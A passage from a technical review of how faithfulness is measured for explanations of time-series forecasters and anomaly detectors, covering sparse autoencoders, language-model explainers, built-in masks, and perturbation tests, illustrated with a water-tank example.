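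The researchers define faithfulness as the ability to predict $f(x)$ from the explanation. This is a weak requirement, since a complete copy of the window or the forecast itself would meet it. Sparse components can also meet it without isolating what the forecaster uses. In the tank whose forecaster reads only temperature and inflow, a single component could represent "warm day, full tank". It would rebuild the window well and preserve the forecast, and switching it off would change the forecast. These results would not show that the forecaster used only the temperature part of the component.

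Oublal and colleagues also prove that ranking the alterations by their average effect gives the right order if the forecasts for altered components are close enough to the true counterfactual forecasts. The proof does not establish whether a trained autoencoder meets this condition.

Their main test removes the components that TimeSAE marks as relevant, decodes what is left into a window $\tilde{x}^-$, and scores the change in output:

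$$\mathcal{F}_x = \lVert f(x) - f(\tilde{x}^-) \rVert^2$$

This is an attempt to measure faithfulness, because it runs the forecaster itself. But it compares forecasts from the real window and a decoded one, so decoding errors also affect the score. Suppose the decoder rebuilds the tank's level of 10 as 7.5. The original tank forecaster then predicts 8 instead of 10, and the score is 4 even with no component removed. Comparing $f(\tilde{x})$ with $f(\tilde{x}^-)$ would avoid this.

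On hourly readings from an electricity transformer station, with PatchTST as the forecaster, TimeSAE scored 2.12, compared with 1.75 for TimeX++ and 1.00 for integrated gradients. CounTS did slightly better on two of five datasets. Decoding errors probably don't explain the whole result. If they did, training without the label-fidelity term should have raised TimeSAE's score, but the score fell to 1.31. The score also grows with the amount removed, so a fair comparison needs removals of equal size.

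A second test compares the explanations with features known to be important, using the area under the precision-recall curve. On artificial data, this shows whether an explanation finds the planted signal, which is evidence of faithfulness only if the model uses that signal. The two tests gave different results when Oublal and colleagues trained TimeSAE on one station and applied it to another. The match with the known features fell from 0.741 to 0.641, and the distance between rebuilt and real series (MMD) rose from 0.016 to 0.089, but the removal score hardly changed, from 2.12 to 2.09.

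That experiment suggests a risk for anomaly detection, because an autoencoder trained on normal windows may rebuild a faulty window as more normal than it was. The autoencoder's components would then describe a window that never occurred. At each alarm, an engineer should at least check that the rebuilt window's anomaly score is similar to the original's.

### Language models that receive only the series

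Language models can turn an alarm into readable sentences, but they can describe the detector only if they receive information about it, and many receive only the time series.

*AXIS* (Lan, Le and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for explaining a user-specified interval of a single-channel series. An unmodified language model receives the interval's values as text, along with "hints", which are numerical summaries from a separate network that has processed the whole series. The researchers tested the method on artificial series with planted patterns such as spikes and level shifts. Other language models wrote questions and reference answers for each series, with a normal version of it for comparison.

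Gemini 2.5 then graded the answers from 1 to 5 against the references. AXIS scored 4.19 on multiple-choice questions, 3.65 on true-or-false questions and 3.02 on open ones. GPT-4o, given only a plot, scored 4.09 on multiple choice. In a separate study, human experts rated and ranked answers to 140 questions. Two experts judged each question, and both could see the expected answer. Grades against the reference answers measure how accurately the text describes the data. This is closest to root-cause accuracy, although the text may describe a symptom, such as a spike, rather than its cause. The experts' ratings and rankings mix this accuracy with plausibility. Neither evaluation measures faithfulness to a detector, because there is no alarm to explain. In several published examples, AXIS correctly answers that the interval contains no anomaly. If a detector had flagged such an interval, the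 answer would be evidence of a false alarm but would not explain why the detector raised it.

Lan and colleagues also set the hint for one time step at a time to zero and measured how the likelihood of the reference answer changed. This tests what the language model itself uses. However, it is unclear whether the hints made the reference answer more or less likely. Most scores were positive, which Lan and colleagues interpret as a sign that the hints helped, but by their published formula a positive score means that the reference answer became more likely without the hint.

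*LLM-Augmented Changepoint Detection* (2026) tests root-cause accuracy more directly. A second language model receives the explanation of a sudden change in a series, along with the event that caused the change, and labels the explanation only "correct" or "incorrect". The explaining model could pass by knowing about historical events, regardless of which calculation detected the change. Stanzione and colleagues also test language models against known answers.

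Language models tend to supply a cause even when the true one is unknown. *Causal Stories from Sensor Traces* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines 14,922 explanations that three models generated for unusual days in students' phone and activity data. The models often described the unusual reading correctly but then attributed it to a plausible cause, such as stress, fatigue or social withdrawal, without enough support in the data. Giving them more data did not reliably help. Instructing them to stay within the evidence reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. The study measures whether an explanation stays within its evidence, which is a precondition for root-cause accuracy.

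### Language models that receive scores or attributions

A language model that also receives the detector's channel errors or attributions can report them in words, as in Wang and colleagues' drone system, described earlier. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) describes an automatic check for such reports. One language model extracts the rank, sign and value that the text gives for each input, and a simple rule compares these with the original table of SHAP values. Any mismatch counts as a faithfulness error, and the model that wrote the text gets feedback for a revision.

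Checking the second model's report against the table of attributions it was given catches invented numbers, but measures only whether the report is faithful to the table. If the table misdescribes the forecasting model, a perfect report repeats the mistake. An accurate report of attributions for the forecast would also pass every check, even though those attributions don't account for the deviation that triggered the alarm.

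*NEURON* (2026), a medical system, presents SHAP values as written narratives. The narratives mentioned the inputs that accounted for 94% of the total SHAP attribution. On criteria meant to reflect human judgement, they scored 0.807 overall, compared with 0.558 for the raw SHAP values. For helping readers make sense of the result, the scores were 0.793 and 0.270. The 94% figure measures agreement with the attributions, while the human-aligned criteria mostly measure plausibility. The narratives were therefore more plausible than the raw values, but they added no information about the model and left out about 6% of the attribution.

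### Language models that are the detector

If the language model makes the decision itself, the explanation no longer comes from a second model, but it may still fail to describe how the model decided. *Tiny but Trusted* (Zhou, Wahed and colleagues, 2026) presents VisAnomReasoner, a vision-language model, which handles images as well as text. It receives a plot of a series and returns the anomalous intervals with a step-by-step explanation. The researchers trained it on explanations from four larger models that were given the correct intervals beforehand, so the training explanations justify known answers rather than record how any model found an anomaly.

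In the paper's "Explanation Faithfulness" study, six people rated 50 explanations of 25 plots on a scale from 1 to 5. Each plot had one explanation from VisAnomReasoner and one from the model before training. The raters could see the plot and the true interval, but they didn't know which model had written each explanation.

| Criterion | Before training | VisAnomReasoner |
|---|---|---|
| Visual support | 2.27 | 3.94 |
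| Correct type of anomaly | 2.03 | 3.75 |
| Avoids unsupported claims | 1.91 | 3.84 |
| Justifies the decision | 1.75 | 3.85 |

VisAnomReasoner received the higher overall rating in 104 of 112 paired comparisons. This is good evidence that people find its explanations better supported, but the study doesn't measure faithfulness as this field usually defines it. The second criterion measures accuracy about the anomaly, and the other three measure plausibility, which raters checked against the plot. If the model had flagged a harmless bump and truthfully explained why, raters who could see the true interval would have given the explanation a lower rating. GPT-4o also preferred VisAnomReasoner's explanation for 69.6% of 740 series, but that comparison has the same limitation.

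Zhou and colleagues also found that training on explanations improved detection. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 61.9% with training on intervals alone to 73.9% when explanations were added. Learning to write explanations evidently changed how the model detects anomalies, but any particular explanation may not give the reasons for the model's decision. For example, redrawing the same data at another image size raised the F1 score to 78.8%, and an explanation that mentions only spikes and shifts in the data would omit this influence.

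*Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (2025) comes closer to testing faithfulness. It used language models to classify tables of financial data, asked them for their reasons, and compared these with SHAP values computed from the models' own outputs. The agreement was low. Some of the disagreement may come from SHAP, whose values depend on the background data, but reasons that closely matched the models' behaviour should have agreed better.

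### Changing the detector and keeping the series

One could test whether a written explanation describes the detector by keeping the series fixed, replacing the detector with one that relies on different channels, and checking whether the text changes accordingly. On the cold day in the tank, a detector that reads the temperature raises an alarm. A second detector that reads the level could also raise one if its threshold were very low. Only the text about the first alarm should mention the temperature.

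No study from 2026 appears to have tested whether the explanation changes when the detector is replaced. Zhu and colleagues vary the evidence and the instructions, and Lan and colleagues remove hints, but neither replaces a detector. If two detectors flag the same interval, a language model that receives only the series and the interval gets identical input, so its text can differ only by chance. If the language model receives attributions, its text would probably change, but the experiment would then test the attributions as much as the writing.

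### Building the explanation into the forecaster

A common reply to all these problems is that the forecaster should produce its own explanation as part of its calculation. IB-Forecast, by Zheng, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Information Bottleneck Learning for Faithful Time Series Forecasting Explanations*, does this with a mask:

1. Subtract each channel's average over the window, divide by its standard deviation, and remove a learned daily or similar cycle. What remains are the deviations $D$.
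2. Cut each channel's deviations into patches of 12 time steps.
3. Let a small "gate" network read all the patches and decide which to open, within a set budget. This gives a mask $m$ of zeros and ones.
4. Forecast the future deviations from the open patches alone.
5. Put the cycle, the scale and the average back.

With $\mu$ and $\sigma$ for the averages and standard deviations, $Q$ for the cycle and $g$ for the network in step 4, the forecast is

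$$\hat{y} = \sigma\,\big(g(m \odot D) + Q\big) + \mu$$

On three datasets, the model used only 14% to 20% of the patches. Its average squared error over five datasets was 0.344, almost the same as the 0.343 of the best black-box forecaster in the comparison. The mask raised squared error by at most 3.5% compared with using the whole window.

The guarantee of faithfulness holds only for a given average, scale and cycle. With those fixed, the forecast depends on just the mask and the open patches. But the average and scale come from the whole window. A reading in a closed patch that is 96 units too high raises the average of a 96-step window by 1 and also changes the scale, and both affect the forecast. A constant sensor offset is worse because it doesn't change the deviations, so the mask is the same as for a healthy sensor and the fault appears only in the average.

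The gate network also takes every patch as input, so a closed patch can influence the forecast by determining which others are open, which the mask doesn't show.

To compare explanations, Zheng and colleagues masked the highest-ranked inputs and measured how much the forecast changed, then masked all the other inputs instead and measured the change again. The score is the first change minus the second, each divided by the change when every input is masked. A negative score means that masking the highest-ranked inputs changes the forecast less than masking all the others.

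| Forecaster and explanation | Electricity, hourly | Electricity, every 15 minutes | Weather |
|---|---|---|---|
| IB-Forecast, own mask | 0.950 | 0.923 | 0.848 |
| IB-Forecast, patches hidden one at a time | 0.820 | 0.637 | 0.703 |
| IB-Forecast, random ranking | −0.682 | −0.547 | −0.591 |
| DLinear, own weights | 0.387 | 0.521 | 0.838 |
| PatchDecomp, own contributions | −0.211 | −0.165 | 0.408 |
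| Temporal Fusion Transformer, own weights | −1.478 | −0.347 | 0.420 |

The last two forecasters were designed to be interpretable, yet their own explanations scored below zero on two of three datasets. The Temporal Fusion Transformer ranks inputs by its attention and channel-selection weights. On the hourly data, keeping only the top-ranked inputs moved the forecast more than twice as far as masking every input did. Those weights do not show which inputs are enough to produce the forecast.

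A faithful explanation can still score low. DLinear is linear, so its attributions are exact, but it scored only 0.387 on the hourly data because its forecast draws on the whole window and the test keeps only a small part. PatchDecomp's forecast is an exact sum of contributions from its patches. Its attention weights probably change when the test removes patches, so the contributions are correct for the original window but don't predict the effect of a deletion.

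The test also suits IB-Forecast unusually well. It replaces deleted readings with the values that a closed gate implies, and it holds the average and the scale fixed, so it can't measure their influence. If the gates stayed the same, keeping only the open patches would leave the forecast unchanged. But the forecast changed by 7% to 13% of the maximum, probably because the gate network produced a different mask for the altered window.

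*Explainable time-series forecasting with sampling-free SHAP for Transformers* (Hertel, Pütz and colleagues, 2025) presents SHAPformer, a forecaster trained on incomplete inputs to make Shapley values easier to compute. It forecasts a week of electricity demand from the previous week's demand and from calendar and weather data. Each past day's demand and each of the other variables forms a group, which has a 50% chance of being hidden during training. The model hides a group by setting its attention weights to zero, so the group needs no replacement values.

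With 13 groups there are 8,192 coalitions, few enough to evaluate them all. An explanation takes 0.6 seconds, compared with 484 seconds for a standard SHAP estimate on an ordinary transformer. The model's forecast error was about 1% higher than that transformer's. The Shapley values are exact for these groups and for the model's own way of handling absent groups. However, if the groups are hidden independently during training, the model receives all 13 in only one of 8,192 examples, although it normally gets the complete input in use.

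Hertel and colleagues argue that SHAPformer's explanations are true to both the model and the data. On artificial data, they compared these explanations with those from applying SHAP to the process that generated the data. Most of the importances matched, although SHAPformer assigned too little importance to the month. This supports their claim about the data, but their claim about the model rests on SHAPformer's design because they did not separately test what information the model uses.

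On the real demand data, the previous week's demand was the most important input in SHAPformer's explanations, whereas the hour and the day of the week ranked first in the SHAP values for the ordinary transformer. Some of this difference may come from the two ways of computing SHAP values, but Hertel and colleagues take it as a sign that two forecasters with nearly equal accuracy can rely on different inputs. SHAPformer, like a surrogate, therefore can't stand in for a detector that is already running. To use it, a plant would have to replace its forecaster and set a new threshold.

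Both designs explain the forecast rather than the alarm. SHAPformer is easy to adapt to explain the alarm because it has already computed a forecast for every coalition. Once the real values arrive, one can replace the forecasts in the Shapley formula with their squared errors, without running the model again.

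## Tests that intervene on the forecaster

Several of the studies described so far tested explanations by changing the model's input and running the model again. If an attribution ranks the level reading first, replacing that reading should affect the output more than replacing any other. Such tests can measure faithfulness because they compare the explanation with the model's behaviour, and they don't need fault labels or human raters. But the tester has to choose several settings, and these can determine which explanation scores best.

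### Deletion and insertion curves

A deletion test replaces the readings in a window with baseline values, starting with the highest-ranked, and tracks the model's output. An insertion test starts from a window of baseline values and restores the real readings in the same order. Write $w^{(k)}$ for the window after $k$ deletions, $n$ for the number of readings and $F$ for the tracked output. The area under the deletion curve is then

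$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{F(w^{(k-1)}) + F(w^{(k)})}{2}$$

For a classifier, $F$ is the probability of the predicted class, so a small deletion area and a large insertion area count as success. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) subtracts the deletion area from the insertion area to get a single score.

The area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) averages the drops in output instead, usually over only the first $L$ deletions:

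$$\mathrm{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{k=0}^{L}\big[F(w) - F(w^{(k)})\big]$$

Ozyegen, Ilic and Cevik (2020), in *Evaluation of Local Explanation Methods for Multivariate Time Series Forecasting*, adapted this measure to forecasts. They advised against replacing readings with zeros, because a reading that is already zero would then appear to contribute nothing, and random noise can add peaks and slopes that affect the forecast. They therefore used averages over either the window or the whole dataset. As with Dynamask, replacing readings with the window average can't reveal dependence on a stuck sensor.

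### Deleting readings in the tank

The table shows how the tank forecaster responds when each reading is set to its baseline of 5 or 2. The forecast's attributions are 4 for the level and 1 for the inflow, so the correct ranking puts the level first.

| Readings at baseline | Forecast | Score, gauge at 16 | Score, gauge at 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 36 | 36 |
| Level | 6 | 100 | 4 |
| Inflow | 9 | 49 | 25 |
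| Both | 5 | 121 | 1 |

If the tester measures the absolute change in the forecast, the correct ranking scores higher, with an AOPC of (0 + 4 + 5)/3 = 3, compared with 2 for the reverse order.

Now suppose the tester tracks the anomaly score with the gauge at 16, and keeps the classifier's rule that deleting important inputs should lower the output. Deleting the level raises the score from 36 to 100, and deleting the inflow raises it only to 49. The reverse order therefore gets a higher AOPC (−32.7) than the correct ranking (−49.7). Deleting the level, the most important reading, raises the score because that reading had moved the forecast closer to 16. With the gauge at 4, the same rule gives the correct ranking the higher AOPC, 22.3 compared with 15.3.

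With the gauge at 16, the two rankings tie if we track only the alarm, because every score in that column exceeds the threshold of 9. *The Calibrated Deepfake Trust Score (CDTS)* (2026) describes a similar problem in detectors of faked images. Good detectors gave scores so close to 1 that the deletion curves ranked the detectors in the opposite order to every other measure. The paper's solution was to delete one image patch at a time and compute the rank correlation between the patches' importance and the effects of deleting them.

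Tests on forecasters often count a larger error as success. *GroupSegment-SHAP* (2026) and *TS-MULE* (2021) do this, and so does the TempShap paper, with a score adapted from earlier work. The rule makes sense while forecasts are accurate, because almost any change makes them worse, but during an alarm the forecast is already wrong and a change can reduce the error. With the gauge at 4, deleting the level cuts the error by 32 and deleting the inflow cuts it by 11, so the rule ranks the inflow higher. A method that passes such a test on normal data may therefore fail it on alarms, even if its explanations are equally good.

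The TempShap test also ranked the readings on one set of windows and deleted them in another. That shows whether attributions capture the forecaster's general behavior, but not whether the explanation of a particular alarm is correct. The two sets may not be very independent, because the windows are 24 steps long, start one step apart and come from the same shuffled test data. A window in one set can therefore share 23 steps with a window in the other.

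Deletion tests can expose a ranking that puts irrelevant readings first. They can't detect attributions of the wrong size, since 4 and 1 give the same order as 400 and 1. They also work poorly when two gauges are interchangeable, because deleting only one has no effect, however faithful the ranking. Deletions also tend to make the window less like the training data, so the dispute over unrealistic inputs described earlier applies here too.

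### Infidelity

Infidelity does test the sizes of the attributions. It treats each attribution in $\phi$ as a slope, uses the slopes to predict how the output responds to a random change $I$ in the window, and averages the squared prediction errors:

$$\mathrm{INFD} = \mathbb{E}_I\Big[\big(\phi \cdot I - [F(w) - F(w - I)]\big)^2\Big]$$

Lower infidelity is better. The formula multiplies each reading's score by the change in that reading, so contributions such as 4 and 1 must first be divided by the readings' distances from their baselines, 5 and 2. This gives 0.8 and 0.5, which are the forecaster's coefficients, so the infidelity is zero for any $I$.

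For the squared error, the best explanation depends on the changes the tester picks. With the gauge at 16, the gradient is −9.6 for the level and −6 for the inflow. Dividing the Shapley values of −68 and −17 by 5 and 2 gives −13.6 and −8.5.

| Change to the window | Original score minus new score | Gradient's prediction | Shapley prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level to baseline | −64 | −48 | −68 |
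| Inflow to baseline | −13 | −12 | −17 |
| Both to baseline | −85 | −60 | −85 |
| Level lowered by 0.1 | −0.97 | −0.96 | −1.36 |

If the three baseline replacements are equally likely, the infidelity is 294 for the gradient and 10.7 for the Shapley values. If the test uses only small changes like the one in the last row, the gradient is nearly perfect and the Shapley values are off by 40%.

Infidelity can detect wrong signs and proportions, but because it squares each mismatch, a few large changes can dominate the average. A related measure, faithfulness correlation, replaces random groups of readings and correlates the change in output with the sum of those readings' attributions. It therefore checks proportions but not absolute size, and it also depends on the tester's choices. *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (2025) warns that any choice of perturbations biases the evaluation,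 and presents its faithfulness correlations as valid only for its own image-specific protocol.

### Randomising the weights

If an explanation describes what a forecaster has learned, it should change when the learned weights do. To test this, one copies the forecaster, adds random noise $\varepsilon$ to its trained weights $\theta$, and explains the same window again. With $A$ for the attribution, the result can be summarised as a rank correlation:

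$$\rho = \mathrm{corr}_{\text{rank}}\big(A(w;\theta),\; A(w;\theta+\varepsilon)\big)$$

*For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* calls this a common sanity check. A correlation that stays near 1 under heavy noise suggests that the explanation depends mostly on the data. PUPAE and a language model that receives only the series would both fail, because neither gets any information about the forecaster.

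Suppose noise changes the tank's coefficients from 0.8 and 0.5 to 0.1 and 1.2. The contributions change from 4 and 1 to 0.5 and 2.4, so their order reverses. A method that reported only how far each reading was from its baseline would give 5 and 2 both times.

Passing this test proves little, because a method that always reversed the true ranking would also pass. A faithful method can also fail it. If the inflow meter jumps to 102, its reading contributes 100 times its coefficient, while the level contributes 5 times its own. If both coefficients are positive, the inflow stays first unless its coefficient is less than a twentieth of the level's, so even exact attributions hardly change their order. Alarms often involve extreme readings like this, so the test should include ordinary windows as well.

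### Planting a known effect

Feature injection gives the model a dependence of known size and checks whether the explanation recovers it. In the example that Zhao and Ma give, raising an item's price from \$10 to \$11 takes 10 units off its demand, which falls from 102 to 92. For a second item, cutting the price from \$20 to \$19 adds 5 units. One then trains a model on the altered demand and compares the attributions for price with the planted effects:

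$$r = \mathrm{corr}\big(\phi_{\text{price}},\; \text{planted effect}\big)$$

Zhao and Ma's correlation of 0.961 comes from this test. A correlation can't reveal a wrong scale, because attributions that were all half the correct size would still give a correlation of 1. Zhao and Ma report that the two scales did differ. They also warn that the test mostly covers the main effect of the planted input, not its interactions with other inputs.

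A bigger problem for judging faithfulness to the forecaster is that the paper describes retraining only the surrogate on the altered data. The result shows that the surrogate learned the price effect and that its Shapley values recovered it, but not that the AutoGluon ensemble uses the same inputs as the surrogate.

Testing a forecaster directly requires training it on the altered data, then changing the planted input and measuring how far the forecast moves to confirm that the forecaster learned the planted effect. If it did not, a faithful attribution is close to zero, and comparing that attribution with the planted effect would wrongly make it look unfaithful. The retrained forecaster is also no longer the one in use. The same objection applies to ROAR, which *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) leaves out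 of its analysis because the test removes features and retrains the model.

Planting the effect in the model's output instead avoids retraining. In the tank example, one could add 0.1 times the outdoor temperature to the existing forecast. With a temperature of 20 and a baseline of 10, the correct attribution for temperature is 1, regardless of the rest of the forecaster. This tests whether a method can find a simple dependence alongside the real forecaster's complicated ones, but not whether it explains the complicated ones correctly.

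### A sales forecaster and the attribution behind its test

*How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?* (Kechyn, 2026) applied deletion and insertion tests to a convolutional network that forecasts grocery sales. The network was trained on 174,685 series, each for one item in one store, and uses 90 days of sales and promotions to forecast the next 16 days. For 30 randomly chosen series, the tests compared how much the forecast changed when inputs were deleted or inserted in the order ranked by the attribution with how much it changed when the order was random. The average gap was 0.217 for deletion and 0.271 for insertion, both statistically significant. Repeating the tests with five random seeds gave gaps of 0.216 to 0.263 for deletion and 0.269 to 0.284 for insertion.

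The test almost certainly ranked SHAP values, not the attributions from the paper's main method. The main method starts from a window of baseline values, reveals groups of inputs such as the recent trend or the promotions in a fixed order, and records how much each group changes the forecast. The SHAP values are gradient-based estimates, one for every position in the window. A figure caption calls the tested attributions "counterfactual", which suggests the main method, but the test ranks single positions, and its seeds control the random background data for SHAP, which the main method doesn't use.

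That leaves the group contributions untested. They add up exactly to the difference between the real and baseline forecasts, but they would do so whatever order the groups were revealed in. For the tank's squared error with the gauge at 16, revealing the level first gives −72 for the level and −13 for the inflow, while revealing the inflow first gives −64 and −21. Both pairs add up to −85. Kechyn acknowledges that individual contributions depend on the order and the baseline. The paper also reports that SHAP values summed over a group could wrongly suggest that the model ignored promotions, so a good result for SHAP doesn't necessarily apply to the group method.

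The gaps varied widely between series, with standard deviations of 0.24 for deletion and 0.44 for insertion. If the gaps were normally distributed, the attribution's ranking would have done worse than the random order on about one series in five for deletion and one in four for insertion. An average over 30 series is therefore weak support for any single explanation.

### NVExplain and the problem with random controls

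Li, Ravikiran and Gautam (2026), in *NVExplain*, compared several rankings of past time steps (lags) for MOMENT, a foundation model. They replaced the top-ranked lags with each channel's dataset mean and checked every future step $h$ separately. With $\hat y_h$ for the original forecast and $\hat y_h^{\text{top}}$ for the new one, a step passes if

$$\frac{|\hat y_h^{\text{top}} - \hat y_h|}{|\hat y_h| + \epsilon} \ge \alpha \quad\text{and}\quad |\hat y_h^{\text{top}} - \hat y_h| \ge \gamma\,\Delta_h^{\text{control}}$$

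The control $\Delta_h^{\text{control}}$ is the change from deleting random and bottom-ranked lags, and $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. The table gives the percentage of steps that passed. "Semantic flow", the paper's own method, is based on how much the model's internal state changes as the window moves forward.

| Ranking | Transformer station | Flu-like illness | Exchange rates | Weather |
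|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 13.9 | 17.0 | 17.3 | 7.4 |
| Attention weights | 21.8 | 15.6 | 13.3 | 54.2 |
| Integrated gradients | 83.8 | 76.1 | 83.8 | 48.5 |
| TimeSHAP | 99.1 | 44.4 | 67.6 | 64.8 |
| Semantic flow | 99.1 | 67.1 | 88.9 | 96.3 |

The gap between TimeSHAP's pass rates, 99.1% on one dataset and 44.4% on another, may partly reflect where each dataset's scale starts rather than how faithful the explanations are. The first condition divides the change in the forecast by the forecast's size, which depends on that starting point. In the tank, a change of 4 in a forecast of 10 is 40%, but if engineers measured the level from a point 90 units lower, the forecast would be 100 and the same change would be 4%. The paper also doesn't state $\alpha$ or $\gamma$. Comparisons within a dataset are safer. On the illness data, integrated gradients beat TimeSHAP on both the pass rate and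 AOPC (0.177 against 0.074), so TimeSHAP probably missed influential lags there.

The two measures don't always agree. On the weather data, attention weights had a higher AOPC than TimeSHAP (0.092 against 0.071) but a lower pass rate. On the transformer station, attention had an AOPC of 0.229, twice that of a random order, but deleting its lowest-ranked lags changed the forecast even more. This may be because attention gives neighbouring lags similar weights, so the test deleted whole stretches of the series, which may disturb a forecast more than scattered deletions do. A fairer random control would delete stretches of the same length.

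The paper's own method illustrates why a random control is not enough. Its published formula for the importance of lag $j$ is

$$S(j,h) = \sum_{a=0}^{j-1} m_{t-1-a}\,e^{-a/s_h}$$

where $m$ is the size of each change in the internal state and $s_h$ sets how quickly older changes lose weight. No term in the sum can be negative, so the score can only rise with $j$. If Li and colleagues computed it as published, the lags come in the same order for every window and every forecaster. They describe a map that concentrates on recent lags, so the numbering may run the other way in practice, but that would not make the order depend on the forecaster. A fixed rule such as "newest first" might then have passed just as often. Randomising the weights would reveal this at once, because the order would stay the same.

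*Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, lists both naive and random explanations among useful comparisons. For images, an edge detector can serve as the naive explanation. For a window of readings, an obvious equivalent is to rank the readings from newest to oldest, but neither Kechyn nor Li and colleagues included this comparison.

### An acoustic detector tested on its own error

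Elrashid, Deschênes and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Faithful Explanations in Acoustic Anomaly Detection*, tested explanations of a detector's error rather than of a forecast. Their autoencoders reconstruct ten-second recordings of an industrial wood planer, and a high reconstruction error indicates a broken, stuck or uneven board. The test replaces the parts of a recording that an explanation highlights with the model's own reconstruction of them, then runs the model again. With $E_1$ for the original error and $E_2$ for the new one, the score is

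$$\max\Big(1 - \frac{E_2}{E_1},\; 0\Big)$$

Here success means the error falls, which suits the question of what made the recording look abnormal. The highest scores came from the error map of an autoencoder trained to fill in masked parts of the sound. This map shows where the recording differs from its reconstruction.

The test strongly favours the error map, which highlights the places where the recording and the reconstruction differ most, because the test removes exactly this difference. The error may not fall by the full amount, since the autoencoder makes a new reconstruction from the altered recording. In a forecasting detector, no other ranking of observed values could beat the ranking by channel error. The forecast uses only earlier readings, so replacing a channel's observed value with its forecast removes exactly that channel's error from the score. The ranking by channel error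 would therefore score best without providing any information about which past readings led to the forecast.

The lower limit of zero also hides negative values. Deleting the tank's level with the gauge at 16 gives 1 − 100/36 ≈ −1.8, which the formula raises to 0, the same score that a reading with no effect gets.

One version of the test also mixes faithfulness with agreement with human experts, because it replaces a one-second segment only if the segment overlaps an interval the experts had marked as anomalous. Sounds outside those intervals never enter the test, even if the detector relied on them. The other version replaces single time frames and doesn't use the human labels. Elrashid and colleagues separately measured overlap with the marked intervals, and the saliency map had the highest F-score, 0.63.

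### Why correct tests can disagree

Shanklin and colleagues built a small example in which three standard tests each give the best score to a different explanation of the same output. The model has four on-off inputs, and its output is 20 when all are on. Switching off one input at a time lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 and 1. Infidelity here uses only these single-input changes. Comprehensiveness is the drop in output after switching off the two highest-ranked inputs, and sufficiency is the drop after switching off the other two.

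| Attributions | Top two inputs | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

None of these results comes from noise or unrealistic inputs. Deleting input 3 or input 4 alone changes the output little, but deleting both lowers it by 19. Each can therefore largely replace the other, which a test that deletes only one input at a time can't detect.

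Shanklin and colleagues trace such disagreements to three choices: which inputs to compare, which response counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results. They argue that the general requirement of faithfulness leaves these choices open, because a list of important inputs can be read in several ways. It may mean that the output depends on these inputs, that they are enough to produce it, or that changing them would move it by a certain amount. Each claim needs its own test. Their analysis covers outputs for which a higher value means more support for the result being explained. They note that for other regression outputs, the tester must specify which changes count as favourable. The tank's score is one of these other outputs.

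They use the notices that US lenders must send to rejected applicants to illustrate how the purpose can determine the choice. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of credit add 4 to the risk score only when they occur together, while late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values give 2 to each of the interacting factors, so a notice with two reasons lists the late payments and the inquiries. But fixing either interacting factor alone would lower the score by 4, while fixing either listed factor alone would lower it by at most 3. Shapley values divide responsibility for the score among the factors, but an applicant looking for an error worth correcting needs to know the effect of each single change. An operator deciding which sensor to check first has a similar need.

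The result of a test depends on which output it uses as well as which claim it checks. Dasgupta and colleagues measure consistency, the probability that two inputs with the same explanation also get the same prediction. They prove that SHAP is perfectly consistent because its values add up to the prediction minus a constant. But attributions of the forecast are the same whether or not there is an alarm, so they can be perfectly consistent for the forecast but not for the alarm. The measure also depends on the data the model receives in use, so a result from summer may not hold in winter.

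### How a replacement value can pick the winner

An explanation method has an advantage when the test replaces readings in the same way that the method does. Suppose the tank's level has averaged 9.5 over the past hour and its inflow has averaged 1. Replacing the level with its recent average changes the forecast by 0.4, and replacing the inflow with its recent average changes it by 1.5. With the original baselines of 5 for the level and 2 for the inflow, the changes are 4 and 1. An explanation based on recent averages therefore ranks the inflow first, while one based on the original baselines ranks the level first. Both describe the forecaster correctly, but each scores better on the test that uses its own replacement values.

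*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) describes the extreme case for language models. Value Zeroing scores an input by the effect of setting it to zero, so in theory it should be the upper bound in deletion and insertion tests that track the same effect. A high score then mainly confirms that the method and the test perform the same calculation. A similar match between method and test may explain the reversal reported earlier for TempShap, which uses training means. TempShap usually beat a simpler method when the test also used training means, but rarely when the test used predicted values.

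Schlegel and Keim (2023), in *A Deep Dive into Perturbations as Evaluation Technique for Time Series XAI*, tried 16 replacement strategies with seven attribution methods on time-series classifiers. On engine-sensor data, saliency maps did best when the test replaced stretches of the series with values below the normal range. These replacements changed the predicted class of 2,088 of 3,601 series. When the test used zeros instead, occlusion did best. Occlusion itself replaces parts of the input, by default with zeros in the software they used.

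Very strong replacements can make a test uninformative. On household appliance data, one method changed the predicted class of 8,906 of 8,926 series when the replacement was the highest value in the dataset. Schlegel and Keim count this as the best result, but a replacement this drastic might change most predictions regardless of the order in which values are replaced. They recommend using several replacement strategies.

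Even under a single test procedure, the ranking of methods can change from one dataset to the next, sometimes by a small margin. In *Predictive Surprise as Self-Grounding Concept Bottleneck for Interpretable Time Series* (2026), the classifier's built-in explanation had the lowest (best) deletion area on epilepsy recordings, but on motion-sensor data a gradient-based version of SHAP scored slightly lower, at 0.411 compared with 0.418.

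### Steps for testing a forecasting detector

A sound test fixes the claim and the settings before anyone sees the results:

1. Choose the output that the explanation is meant to describe. For an alarm, this is usually the anomaly score rather than the forecast. Decide whether the observed values are also open to replacement.
2. Write down what the attributions predict. With the tank's gauge at 16, Shapley values of −68 and −17 predict that deleting either reading raises the score, and that deleting the level raises it more. The observed rises of 64 and 13 count as success.
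3. Use at least two kinds of replacement, including one that none of the compared methods uses. Check that each replacement really changes the readings.
4. Delete equal amounts for every method. *Post-Hoc Uncertainty-Aware Explanations for Deployed Power Quality Disturbance Classifiers via Laplace Approximation* (2026) uses one fixed deletion size so that no method benefits from its own resolution.
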